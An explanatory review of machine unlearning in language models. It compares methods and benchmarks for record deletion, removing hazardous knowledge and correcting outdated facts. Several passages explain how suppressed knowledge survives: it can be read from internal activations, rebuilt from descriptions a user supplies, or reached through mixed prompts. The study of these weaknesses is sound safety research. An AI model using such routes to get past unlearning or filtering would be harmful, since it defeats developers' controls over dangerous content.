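On direct questions, CURE leaked far less than the retrained model, which often guessed correctly because the invented authors follow common patterns. CURE steers away from the right answer even where a model that had never seen that answer might guess it. On WMDP's biology questions, the model Zephyr with CURE still chose one of the four options 97% of the time but was right only 0.08% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Anyone who could get the system to vary its wrong answers might find the right one by elimination. Kim and colleagues also used the benchmark's own questions and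 answers as the content to be forgotten, so the result doesn't show that CURE would catch a hazardous question missing from that content.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can also leak sensitive information. *REDaCT* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each sentence of the reasoning along with the user's question and up to two preceding sentences. Its training examples include the system's own refusals so that it learns not to flag them.

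### The store contains what the model should forget

If Maria asked a company to forget her epilepsy, CURE's store would have to contain a question about her illness with the answer "epilepsy". The company would then hold a searchable collection of the facts that people most wanted erased, each attached to a name. If somebody stole it, the damage could be worse than from a model that occasionally mentions a diagnosis. Keeping the entry would also mean processing her health data, so the company would need a legal ground for it, and Maria could reasonably say that the company had not erased anything.

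A question classifier needs to store less about a person. A system like CURaTE could keep only the embedding of the question "What illness does Maria Keller have?", without the answer. The entry would still reveal that someone had asked the company to forget Maria's illness, and the system would miss questions that describe her without naming her. Storing more about her would help it protect her from these indirect questions.

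Keeping a copy of hazardous knowledge to recognise leaks is easier to justify than keeping a copy of personal data, because no individual has a claim to have it erased. The objection is security, since a complete store would be a catalogue of dangerous answers. A company that runs its own model can guard such a catalogue, but it could not safely publish one with a model that anyone can download. Storing outdated facts, such as the names of former prime ministers, raises neither problem.

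### Questions that are only partly sensitive

Most benchmarks use separate questions to test what the model should forget and what it should retain, so a system can do well by sorting whole questions into two groups. Thaker and colleagues put both kinds in one prompt, joining a question about Nikolai Abilov, an invented author from the forget set, to one about Adwoa Ampomah, an invented author from the retain set. A retrained model correctly named Ampomah and failed to name Abilov, which is the right result.

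Some prompts paired a question about an author to be forgotten with one about a retained author. A model that had learned to prefer refusals declined to answer either part. In the printed example, ECO treated the prompt as harmless and named both authors. More often, both methods treated the whole prompt as forbidden and answered questions about retained authors much worse than when those questions were asked alone. Pairing the questions hardly affected gradient ascent, but its answers about retained authors were worse to begin with.

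A similar test replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19 and a term from the subject being unlearned. This change shouldn't affect anyone who knows the right answer. In college biology, it lowered the original Zephyr's score by 2%, but after unlearning with RMU it lowered the score by 20%.

The benchmark can also make recognition look easier than it is. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refused whenever a TOFU question or answer contained the full name of an author to be forgotten. It was right at least 99.7% of the time, because almost every entry contains a full name. It failed only on one entry that gave just a surname.

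### The same topic for different purposes

Checking an answer against a store works when the excluded content is a particular fact, but it helps less when the same subject is acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable for another. ConceptGuard tests such cases with 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Kale and Harris started from a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's harmful answers to them. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept, and two graduate students merged narrow concepts into broader ones and checked samples of the results. For each of the 2,583 harmful answers that remained, GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer on the same concept. In one pair, the harmful question is a request for a script to steal users' data, and the harmless one is about how to protect such data.

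They trained four models on both halves and then applied unlearning methods to the harmful half. GPT-5.4 scored the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. "Separation" is helpfulness minus harmfulness, so a model that never answers would score 0.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
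|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. The other methods kept more of the helpful answers but left more of the harmful ones. RMU separated the two best, but reached only half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful half. How well the methods separated harmful from helpful answers for a given concept also depended on the model. Automation was among the three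 best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

The figures may be unreliable. The original Llama's helpfulness score of 0.26 is suspiciously low for a model already trained to answer ordinary questions. Kale and Harris also say in one place that they averaged over three runs and in another that they ran each setting once.

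Kale and Harris didn't test any question classifiers, and one might do well on these pairs, since "steal" and "protect" are easy to tell apart. They acknowledge that their harmless examples lean towards defensive and educational uses, and that the difference in style between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 could reveal which questions are harmful. A harder test would use a question that a security engineer and a burglar might ask in the same words. ConceptGuard has no such items, so its "context" is mostly the purpose evident from the question.

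### Knowledge that comes back with the prompt

A user can also supply the information that unlearning removed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model keeps the concepts of cat, size and stripes because it uses them for other animals. If a user then writes that a big, striped cat is called a tiger, the model can answer questions about tigers again. Removing stripes as well would prevent this, but the model would then lose its concept of a zebra.

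The argument applies even to a model retrained without data about tigers, since no unlearning method can remove more than that. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control content must also filter what users write and what the model answers. A filter for the word "tiger" would fail if the user gave the animal another name, and each part of a description may be harmless on its own. A refusal also reveals that the question touched on something forbidden.

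The argument includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real hazards. As with any uplift, how much this would help someone depends on what they already know.

Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave out privacy. If a user pastes in Maria's forum post, the model can repeat her diagnosis, but the user already had it. Her objection to the company training on the post is a separate matter. Supplying text in the prompt often corrects outdated facts, but an old article can also bring back the previous prime minister's name.

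### Question, answer or context

| | The question | The drafted answer | The context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation | Often reveals the purpose, unless the user disguises it | Shows abuse or complete instructions, but not that a harmless detail is part of a larger plan | Earlier messages may reveal the plan; the user's identity is usually unknown |
| Personal data | May contain a name, but may only describe the person | Shows the detail, but not whether the model may disclose it | Depends on where the information came from and on the person's situation |
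| Outdated facts | Shows whether the subject is one that changes | Can be right for one year and wrong for another | Depends on the date the question is about and on a current source |

A checker can recognise an insult from the answer alone, without a list of all possible insults, and complete instructions for doing harm also have a recognisable form. But a checker needs a record about the person to tell that the model must not give out their address or diagnosis. Checking answers against stored records is therefore most useful for personal data, where keeping those records is hardest to defend. Question classifiers take little compute and can serve as a first filter for both harmful content and personal data, but the results on indirect questions are a strong reason not to rely on them alone.

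A classifier that detects questions about outdated facts could usefully trigger a search for current information, but blocking the answer would make no sense. Bae and colleagues come close to this mistake with false information. They put every question from a benchmark of common misconceptions in the forget set, so their ideal system refuses them all. Someone who asks about a misconception would be better served by a correct answer.

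## How does the definition change the method and the test?

Suppose a hospital runs a medical assistant built on a language model and receives three requests. Maria Keller, whose clinic record was in the training data, withdraws her consent and wants the record removed. A security review concludes that the model contains too much specialist knowledge about a dangerous pathogen. A drug regulator lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, which makes the model's answer outdated. Unlearning researchers might call all three inputs sensitive, but the requests have little else in common.

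| | Maria's medical record | Knowledge of a dangerous pathogen | A superseded drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Maria, within the limits of the law | The developer or a regulator, with expert advice | The drug regulator |
| What must go | The influence of her record | The hazardous part of the subject, including texts that nobody listed | The old dose as current advice, but not as history |
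| What the model should say afterwards | Whatever it would have said without the record, usually that it doesn't know | A refusal to hazardous questions and normal answers about related biology | The new dose, or the old one if the question is about the past |
| Standard of comparison | A model retrained without the record | A model trained without any text on the hazardous subject | A model trained with the new guidance added |
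| A fitting test | Membership inference and extraction, compared with the retrained model | Questions on unlisted hazardous material and on neighbouring biology | Questions about the present and the past, and calculations that use the dose |
| A misleading test | How often the model refuses questions about Maria | Membership inference on the listed papers | How far the probability of the old dose has fallen |

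The tests in the last row are all useful but incomplete. A model that refuses every question about Maria protects her from curious strangers, but her record may still affect its parameters. A large fall in the old dose's probability is desirable, but the model may now give no dose, or a third dose that was never correct.

### A dose that is both outdated and dangerous

Some inputs belong to two classes. Suppose a regulator cuts a medicine's maximum daily dose from 4 grams to 2 because the old dose can damage the liver. The old dose is now outdated, and it could also hurt anyone who follows it, which might seem to justify removing it the way knowledge of a pathogen would be removed.

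Removing the old figure from the model would be a mistake. A patient may have an old leaflet that recommends 4 grams, and a nurse may need to know whether somebody who took 4 grams yesterday needs help. Without the old figure, the model would be worse at warning the patient and advising the nurse. The developer should therefore treat the dose as an outdated fact and have the model give the new one. The danger affects how urgent the correction is and how low the error rate has to be. It also means the model must never recommend 4 grams as a current dose.

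A suitable test would include questions about the current and previous maximum doses, and a message from somebody who is about to take eight 500-milligram tablets. Those tablets total 4 grams, but a method that only suppresses the phrase "4 grams" could miss this case. If a user asks how much it would take to secretly injure someone, the problem is harmful generation, and the model should refuse whatever the current maximum is.

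The same approach works for an old dose in Maria's record. If she has the right to have the record erased, the developer should remove it even if the dose is still correct. Removing it doesn't update the general guidance, which needs a separate correction.

### What the methods optimise

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a widely used method from 2024, is a modified form of gradient ascent. It lowers the probability of listed answers, but pushes less as an answer becomes less probable. Its loss is

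$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{fgt}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta_o}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer to forget, and $\theta_o$ is the original model. If $r$ is the ratio inside the inner brackets, differentiating the loss for one answer gives

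$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Plain gradient ascent has the same formula with a constant 1 in place of the fraction. NPO's fraction also starts at 1, because the unlearned model is initially identical to the original. With $\beta = 1$, the fraction falls to about 0.02 once an answer is a hundredth as probable as before, so NPO barely lowers that probability further, while gradient ascent continues at full strength.

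Neither formula contains a retrained model. Suppose the original model gives Maria's diagnosis with probability 0.70, and a model retrained without her record would give it with probability 0.05. NPO's loss is lower at 0.001 than at 0.05, so minimizing it would push the probability below the correct value of 0.05. NPO is suited to suppressing listed answers. A developer could use it for record deletion only by comparing the result with a reference model and stopping when the two match.

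RMU, the method published with the WMDP benchmark, acts on the numbers that the model computes internally. Let $h_\theta(x,t)$ be the list of numbers at one chosen layer for token $t$ of text $x$, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{fgt}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\|h_\theta(x,t)-c\,u\|^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ret}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\|h_\theta(x,t)-h_{\theta_o}(x,t)\|^2\right]$$

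The vector $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets its length. Training pulls the internal numbers towards $c\,u$ on hazardous documents and keeps them close to their original values on the retain set. Because $c\,u$ carries no information about the text, the later layers receive little information about a hazardous document. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

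RMU suits the pathogen better than it suits Maria's record because its effect spreads beyond the listed documents to texts on related subjects, which produce similar internal numbers in the model. A developer wants that spread for a hazardous subject but not for a single record. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation because it makes a model unreliable on certain inputs, whereas a retrained model would lack some information.

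Refusal tuning trains the model to answer each forget question with a refusal $s$, such as "I can't help with that":

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{fgt}}}\left[\log P_\theta(s\mid x)\right]$$

The sensitive answer doesn't appear in this formula, so training affects it only indirectly. That is acceptable for insults and requests to plan a crime, where the target is the model's behaviour. A model that never saw Maria's record would answer a question about her as it would about any stranger, so a special refusal for her name could draw attention to her by revealing that the developer had done something about her. For the drug dose, a refusal is the wrong answer.

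*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that developed WMDP, compared NPO and RMU on two of these targets. RMU was clearly the better choice for the hazardous subject. On WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%, NPO reduced the accuracy of the model Zephyr from 64% to 27%, and RMU reduced it to 29%. But NPO also reduced Zephyr's score on the general MMLU test from 58% to 44%, while RMU reduced it only to 55%.

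The ranking changed on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. When a Llama model with three billion parameters had to forget 1% of the authors, its overall score for forgetting and usefulness was 0.45 with NPO and 0.25 with RMU, against 0.59 for a retrained model. With 10% of the authors and a larger Llama, both methods came close to retraining: NPO scored 0.63 and RMU 0.62, against 0.65. A developer who used WMDP scores to choose a method for Maria's record could therefore pick a poor one.

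### What should replace the lost answer?

Neither NPO nor RMU specifies what the model should say in place of the unwanted answer. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao and colleagues argue that developers should specify this in advance. They say an unlearning target must include a scope, which is the set of inputs the unlearning covers, and a response, which is what the model should say to those inputs.

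They define the scope of a text $x$ for a task $\mathcal{T}$ as every text that expresses the same piece of knowledge:

$$[x]_{\mathcal{T}} = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x} \sim_{\mathcal{T}} x\}$$

The symbol $\sim_{\mathcal{T}}$ means "equivalent for this task". Unlearning has to lower the probability of everything in the scope while keeping the model at least as good on everything outside it. Because equivalence depends on the task, the definition can fit different requests. The scope might be just the record for Maria's request, but it would include rewordings and translations for the pathogen. The drug dose is harder because "the maximum is 4 grams" and "the maximum used to be 4 grams" contain the same figure, but unlearning should remove only the first.

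Training on reasoned refusals is meant to teach the model both which questions to refuse and how to respond to them. Each refusal explains why the question falls under the unlearning target, in the hope that the model will apply the same reasoning to questions it hasn't seen. A second loss, based on gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the original content.

This design is sensible for the pathogen, since a biologist who gets an explained refusal knows that the model isn't broken. It suits Maria's record much less. Liao and colleagues say that the reasoning text contains the knowledge to be removed, so the developer would be training the model on new text about her illness to make it forget the illness. An explanation such as "I can't discuss this person's epilepsy" would also disclose the diagnosis.

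The best replacement for her record is whatever the retrained model would output, and the developer shouldn't write a special reply. The outdated dose needs a specific replacement, which knowledge editing or a search for current guidance can supply. Liao and colleagues are right that the reply needs to be specified, but of the three requests, only the harmful one should get a refusal.

### How TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP score success

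Four benchmarks appear again and again in unlearning research, although a good score means something different on each.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What counts as success | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Answers as probable as in the retrained model | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Six criteria | For privacy leakage, but not for the two memorisation scores |
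| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | Failure to supply the information, even under attack | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Low accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

TOFU's main measure starts from the truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives a correct answer with the probabilities it gives wrong ones. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answers average 0.01, the correct answer is twice as probable. The benchmark adjusts for answer length, and some papers invert the ratio. A tester computes the ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, in both the unlearned and the retrained model, and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

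This test finds the largest gap between two distributions. For example, if 60% of the retrained model's ratios are below 1 but only 20% of the unlearned model's are, the gap at that point is 40 percentage points. A large enough gap shows that the models behave differently. The unlearned model can also fail by making correct answers too improbable, and failure is the right result when the goal is record deletion. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the models behave alike, particularly with few questions.

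MUSE has six criteria: no verbatim memorisation, no memorisation of the content, no privacy leakage, preserved performance on other data, stable results with larger forget sets, and stable results with repeated requests. It measures privacy leakage by comparing how well membership inference works on the unlearned model and on a retrained one. It measures both kinds of memorisation with ROUGE-L, which is based on how much of a reference text reappears in the same order in the model's answer. MUSE counts lower scores as better.

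RWKU tests unlearning with fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues regard both RWKU and WMDP as tests of suppression, because neither compares the model with a retrained one.

They object to treating the four benchmarks as measures of the same thing. A retrained model may share some words with the reference answer by guessing sensibly, so its ROUGE score needn't be zero. A model that refuses everything scores close to zero and looks better, even though it resembles the retrained model less. They say some later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and only check whether the correct answer has disappeared, which tests suppression rather than record deletion. They think scores such as ROUGE and question accuracy can't support a claim of deletion on their own, though they don't consider the metrics themselves flawed.

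Li, Wang and colleagues report that, with 10% of TOFU's authors in the forget set, the smallest Llama model scored 0.58 for forgetting after retraining and 0.59 after RMU. Higher scores count as better, so RMU appears to beat the retrained model, which it should imitate. The difference is tiny and probably means nothing, but if an unlearned model can score higher than the retrained one, the score doesn't measure how close the two are.

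The criticism is weaker for the pathogen. WMDP's guessing rate of 25% is a rough substitute for the score of a model trained without the subject, which no laboratory is likely to train just for this purpose. It is rough because a model with good general knowledge of biology could rule out some wrong options and score above 25% without any hazardous knowledge. A researcher can reasonably report a low WMDP score as evidence of suppressed knowledge, provided the paper doesn't also describe the result as deletion.

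Yoon and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim deletion name their reference model, say how they obtained it, and report how much the unlearned model differs from it on both forgotten and retained material. They also recommend testing for skills the model may have gained from the forget set, using tasks that don't reuse the set's questions. A high score on such a task counts as a failure to delete only if the reference model scores lower.

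### Why membership inference suits a deleted record

Maria complains that the developer trained on her record, and membership inference tests for traces of that training. If the test rates her record as no more likely to have been in the training data than similar records that were never in it, that is some evidence that her record has left no special trace.

Comparing against a retrained model, as MUSE does, makes the test more accurate. If the forget set's records are all from 2023 and the comparison records are all from 2026, even a retrained model may assign higher probability to the older ones, because it was trained on many other texts from that time. The target should then be the retrained model's result, which may not be exactly chance level.

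For the pathogen, the test can be wrong in both directions. A developer could delete three listed papers so thoroughly that nobody could tell they had been in the training data, but the model would be just as hazardous if it had learned the same content from other papers. It would still pass the test. A model that can no longer answer any question about the pathogen could also fail because it assigns unusually high probability to the opening sentences of a listed paper, which hardly matters for safety.

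A membership test, which checks whether a text was in the training data, sometimes doesn't make sense for hazardous content. Developers may write the forget set themselves or take it from a benchmark, so the model may never have trained on those texts.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, similarly distinguish data-level unlearning, for privacy, from knowledge-level unlearning, for copyright and safety. They observe that researchers often judge knowledge-level unlearning with tests designed for data-level unlearning. Even for privacy, membership inference results need caution, because Barez and colleagues describe effective membership inference on large language models as an unsolved problem. A result at chance level may only mean that the test was weak.

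### When the developer knows only part of the bad data

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer finds only some of the training data that caused a problem. They used image classifiers, which let them retrain repeatedly and know exactly which pictures were bad.

In one experiment, the researchers put a small patch of white pixels in the corner of 500 training pictures, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same wrong label. The trained model then chose that label whenever a picture contained the patch. In another experiment, they swapped the labels on half the cat and dog pictures. They then gave the unlearning methods 10% of the manipulated pictures, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, and measured whether the model correctly classified new pictures of the affected kind.

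Retraining without the identified pictures did not reduce the white patch's effect until the developer had found at least 80% of the bad pictures. If the developer had found 350 of the 500, for example, the remaining 150 were enough to preserve the fault. With the cats and dogs, accuracy improved steadily as the developer identified more pictures. Methods that imitate retraining had the same weakness.

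This is a complete failure of concept removal, which aims to remove the fault itself, but not of record deletion. The retrained model is by definition free of the influence of the listed pictures, and the fault comes from pictures that nobody listed.

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data, succeeded against the white patch when it received only 10% of the bad pictures. But it lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points on one data set and three on another, and it had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues suggest that a few parameters produce the response to the patch, whereas many contribute to the confusion. The most important parameter for the patch mattered about 800 times as much for the forget set as for the retain set, while for cats and dogs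 the highest ratio was below 200.

Knowledge of a pathogen is probably more like the cats and dogs, since many texts contribute to it and a model uses much of it for harmless biology. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from image classifiers damaged by wrong labels. Later research has not solved the general problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when developers identify less than 80% of the bad data.

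An incomplete list of sensitive inputs affects the three requests differently. If Maria lists one copy of her record and the developer misses another, the deletion succeeds for the copy she listed, but she will reasonably feel that it is incomplete. For the pathogen, an incomplete list is normal, so the method must be able to generalise from it. For the drug dose, the developer doesn't need to find every old leaflet, because one reliable source for the new dose is more useful.

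### When the forgotten answer returns in other words

Li, Wang and colleagues asked a small Llama model in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. The original model's answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model's answer was "She mainly writes in English," although the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20.

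They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose the original reply has a probability of 0.60, a paraphrase 0.20, a reply in the wrong language 0.05 and everything else 0.15 (these numbers are invented). If unlearning reduces the original reply to almost zero and the others grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to about 0.50 and the reply in the wrong language only to about 0.125. Most of the probability goes to replies the model already favoured, and many of these mean the same thing as the original.

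One correct answer about an author's language proves little, since a model trained without any information about her might still guess English. Li and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by comparing answers across many TOFU questions. They generated a range of answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. NPO's answers were nearly as close as the original model's most probable alternatives, and considerably closer than a retrained model's. This is therefore a failure for both record deletion and concept removal, and scores based on wording don't detect it. It would not be a failure if a publisher only wanted a model to stop reproducing exact sentences.

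Their remedy also lowers the probability of answers the model is likely to give. When a Llama model with eight billion parameters had to forget 5% of the authors, the remedy raised the overall score from NPO's 0.53 to 0.60, close to the retrained model's 0.62. With 1% of the authors, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.49, far below 0.62. For record deletion, the remedy could also suppress too many answers, because a retrained model may legitimately give some of the same ones.

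Jia and colleagues tested whether measures of unlearning on the listed texts also hold for related ones. They trained a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one novel. Fan-fiction sentences further from that novel in the model's internal representation tended to score as less thoroughly unlearned on a membership measure.

They regard this as evidence that the measure is unreliable when the aim is to remove everything derived from the novel. By the standard of record deletion, though, the result is acceptable. The developer removed the novel but left the fan fiction in the training data, so a retrained model would still learn from the fan fiction. Whether the novelist could demand more depends on copyright law.

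Their main experiment covers 18 unlearned models, one for each combination of three language models, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and three forget sets (a novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology material). For each forget set, they generated new sentences that became more probable when the model was trained on the set, but whose internal representations were far from those of the sentences in the set. They then applied seven measures of unlearning to both the new sentences and those in the forget set.

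In 61.1% of cases, the average scores for the listed and the new sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the new sentences mostly appeared less well unlearned. Since Jia and colleagues designed the sentences to expose weaknesses, the figure shows how easily these measures can mislead, not how much knowledge a typical model retains. They also left out comparisons with retrained models as too expensive. The result weakens claims about the toxic comments or the pathogen as a whole, but it is weak evidence about Maria's record, because related sentences from other sources may rightly stay familiar to the model.

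### How the model first learned the fact

The training texts also affect how well unlearning works. Wu and colleagues used 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who someone's father was, and tried to remove 100 of those facts. They ran a similar experiment with the invented authors in the TOFU dataset. The models had between two and eight billion parameters.

Facts that models had learned in three wordings were easier to unlearn than facts learned in one, both on the original sentences and on new rewordings. This is surprising because training on three wordings had also taught the facts more thoroughly. Before unlearning, Llama 2 gave the right completion of a new wording an average probability of 0.68 after training on three wordings of the fact, and 0.47 after training on one. On the training sentences, the averages were 0.92 and 0.95, respectively.

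A plausible explanation is that a model trained on several wordings connects them, so unlearning one affects the others. A model trained on a single wording may store the sentence and the fact more separately. Wu and colleagues varied only the last round of training and used only three versions, so a developer can't conclude that a fact repeated thousands of times on the web would be easy to remove.

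Passages that mix facts to remove with facts to keep are a problem in Maria's case too. A clinic letter about her might contain her diagnosis, her doctor's name and general advice about seizures. If she wants the whole letter deleted, the developer can list it without separating its contents. If she only wants the diagnosis removed, the exact training text is a poor forget set, because unlearning it also removes the facts that should stay.

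Wu and colleagues therefore also tried forget sets with newly written sentences about the target facts. These sentences were never in the training data, so it is impossible to retrain a model that differs only in leaving them out. Mixed passages are a problem when removing a chosen fact, but not when deleting a complete document.

### Information left below the output

A model can stop giving an answer while its internal numbers still contain it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is mathematically possible. In the last step, the model multiplies a list of numbers $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11.

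Now suppose that some direction in $R$ indicates the sensitive answer, but that moving along this direction raises all the scores equally. The output no longer depends on it, yet anyone who examines $R$ can still read it. Reisizadeh and colleagues express this as a limit on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

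$S$ is the sensitive content, $Z$ is the next token and $C$ is the text so far. $\mu_S$ is the average position along the direction for each value of $S$, and $\text{Var}$ measures how much these averages vary. $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the direction affects the tokens' scores. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the output contains no information about $S$. The information in $R$ has a separate lower limit that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so it can remain large even when $\varepsilon$ is 0. The proof shows that sensitive content can be suppressed without being removed, but it doesn't show that any particular method does this.

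A small text generator was trained on the activations at each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and tested on the rest. It recovered substantial information on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even where ordinary output tests indicated success. RMU had looked robust in earlier tests, which only checked whether a simple classifier could pick the right multiple-choice option from the activations. Generating the answer as free text revealed more of the information that remained.

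In one example from MUSE's news articles, the model was asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO the model answered 2004, but a late internal layer still yielded the correct year, 2005. This alone doesn't prove that the model retained information from the article, because the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported and a model that had never seen the article could work out the year. For record deletion, the relevant comparison is how much the same program recovers from a retrained model.

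Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method that trains against such programs at several layers at once. They compared it on MUSE's news articles with SAM, a method designed to prevent forgotten material from returning after further training. After such training, their method left 61% less verbatim memorisation than SAM, but only 19% less memorisation of the content. It therefore did much more to limit the return of exact wording, which matters most to a copyright owner, than the return of facts.

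If Maria's diagnosis can be recovered from the unlearned model's internal numbers but not from a retrained model's, record deletion has failed, however well the unlearned model behaves in conversation. If she only wanted to keep the diagnosis from other users, and the hospital keeps the model on its own computers, suppressing the output may be enough. The remaining knowledge of the pathogen means that concept removal has failed, which matters most if outsiders can download the model and examine or retrain it. The old drug dose should remain in the model, which needs it to recognise an overdose.
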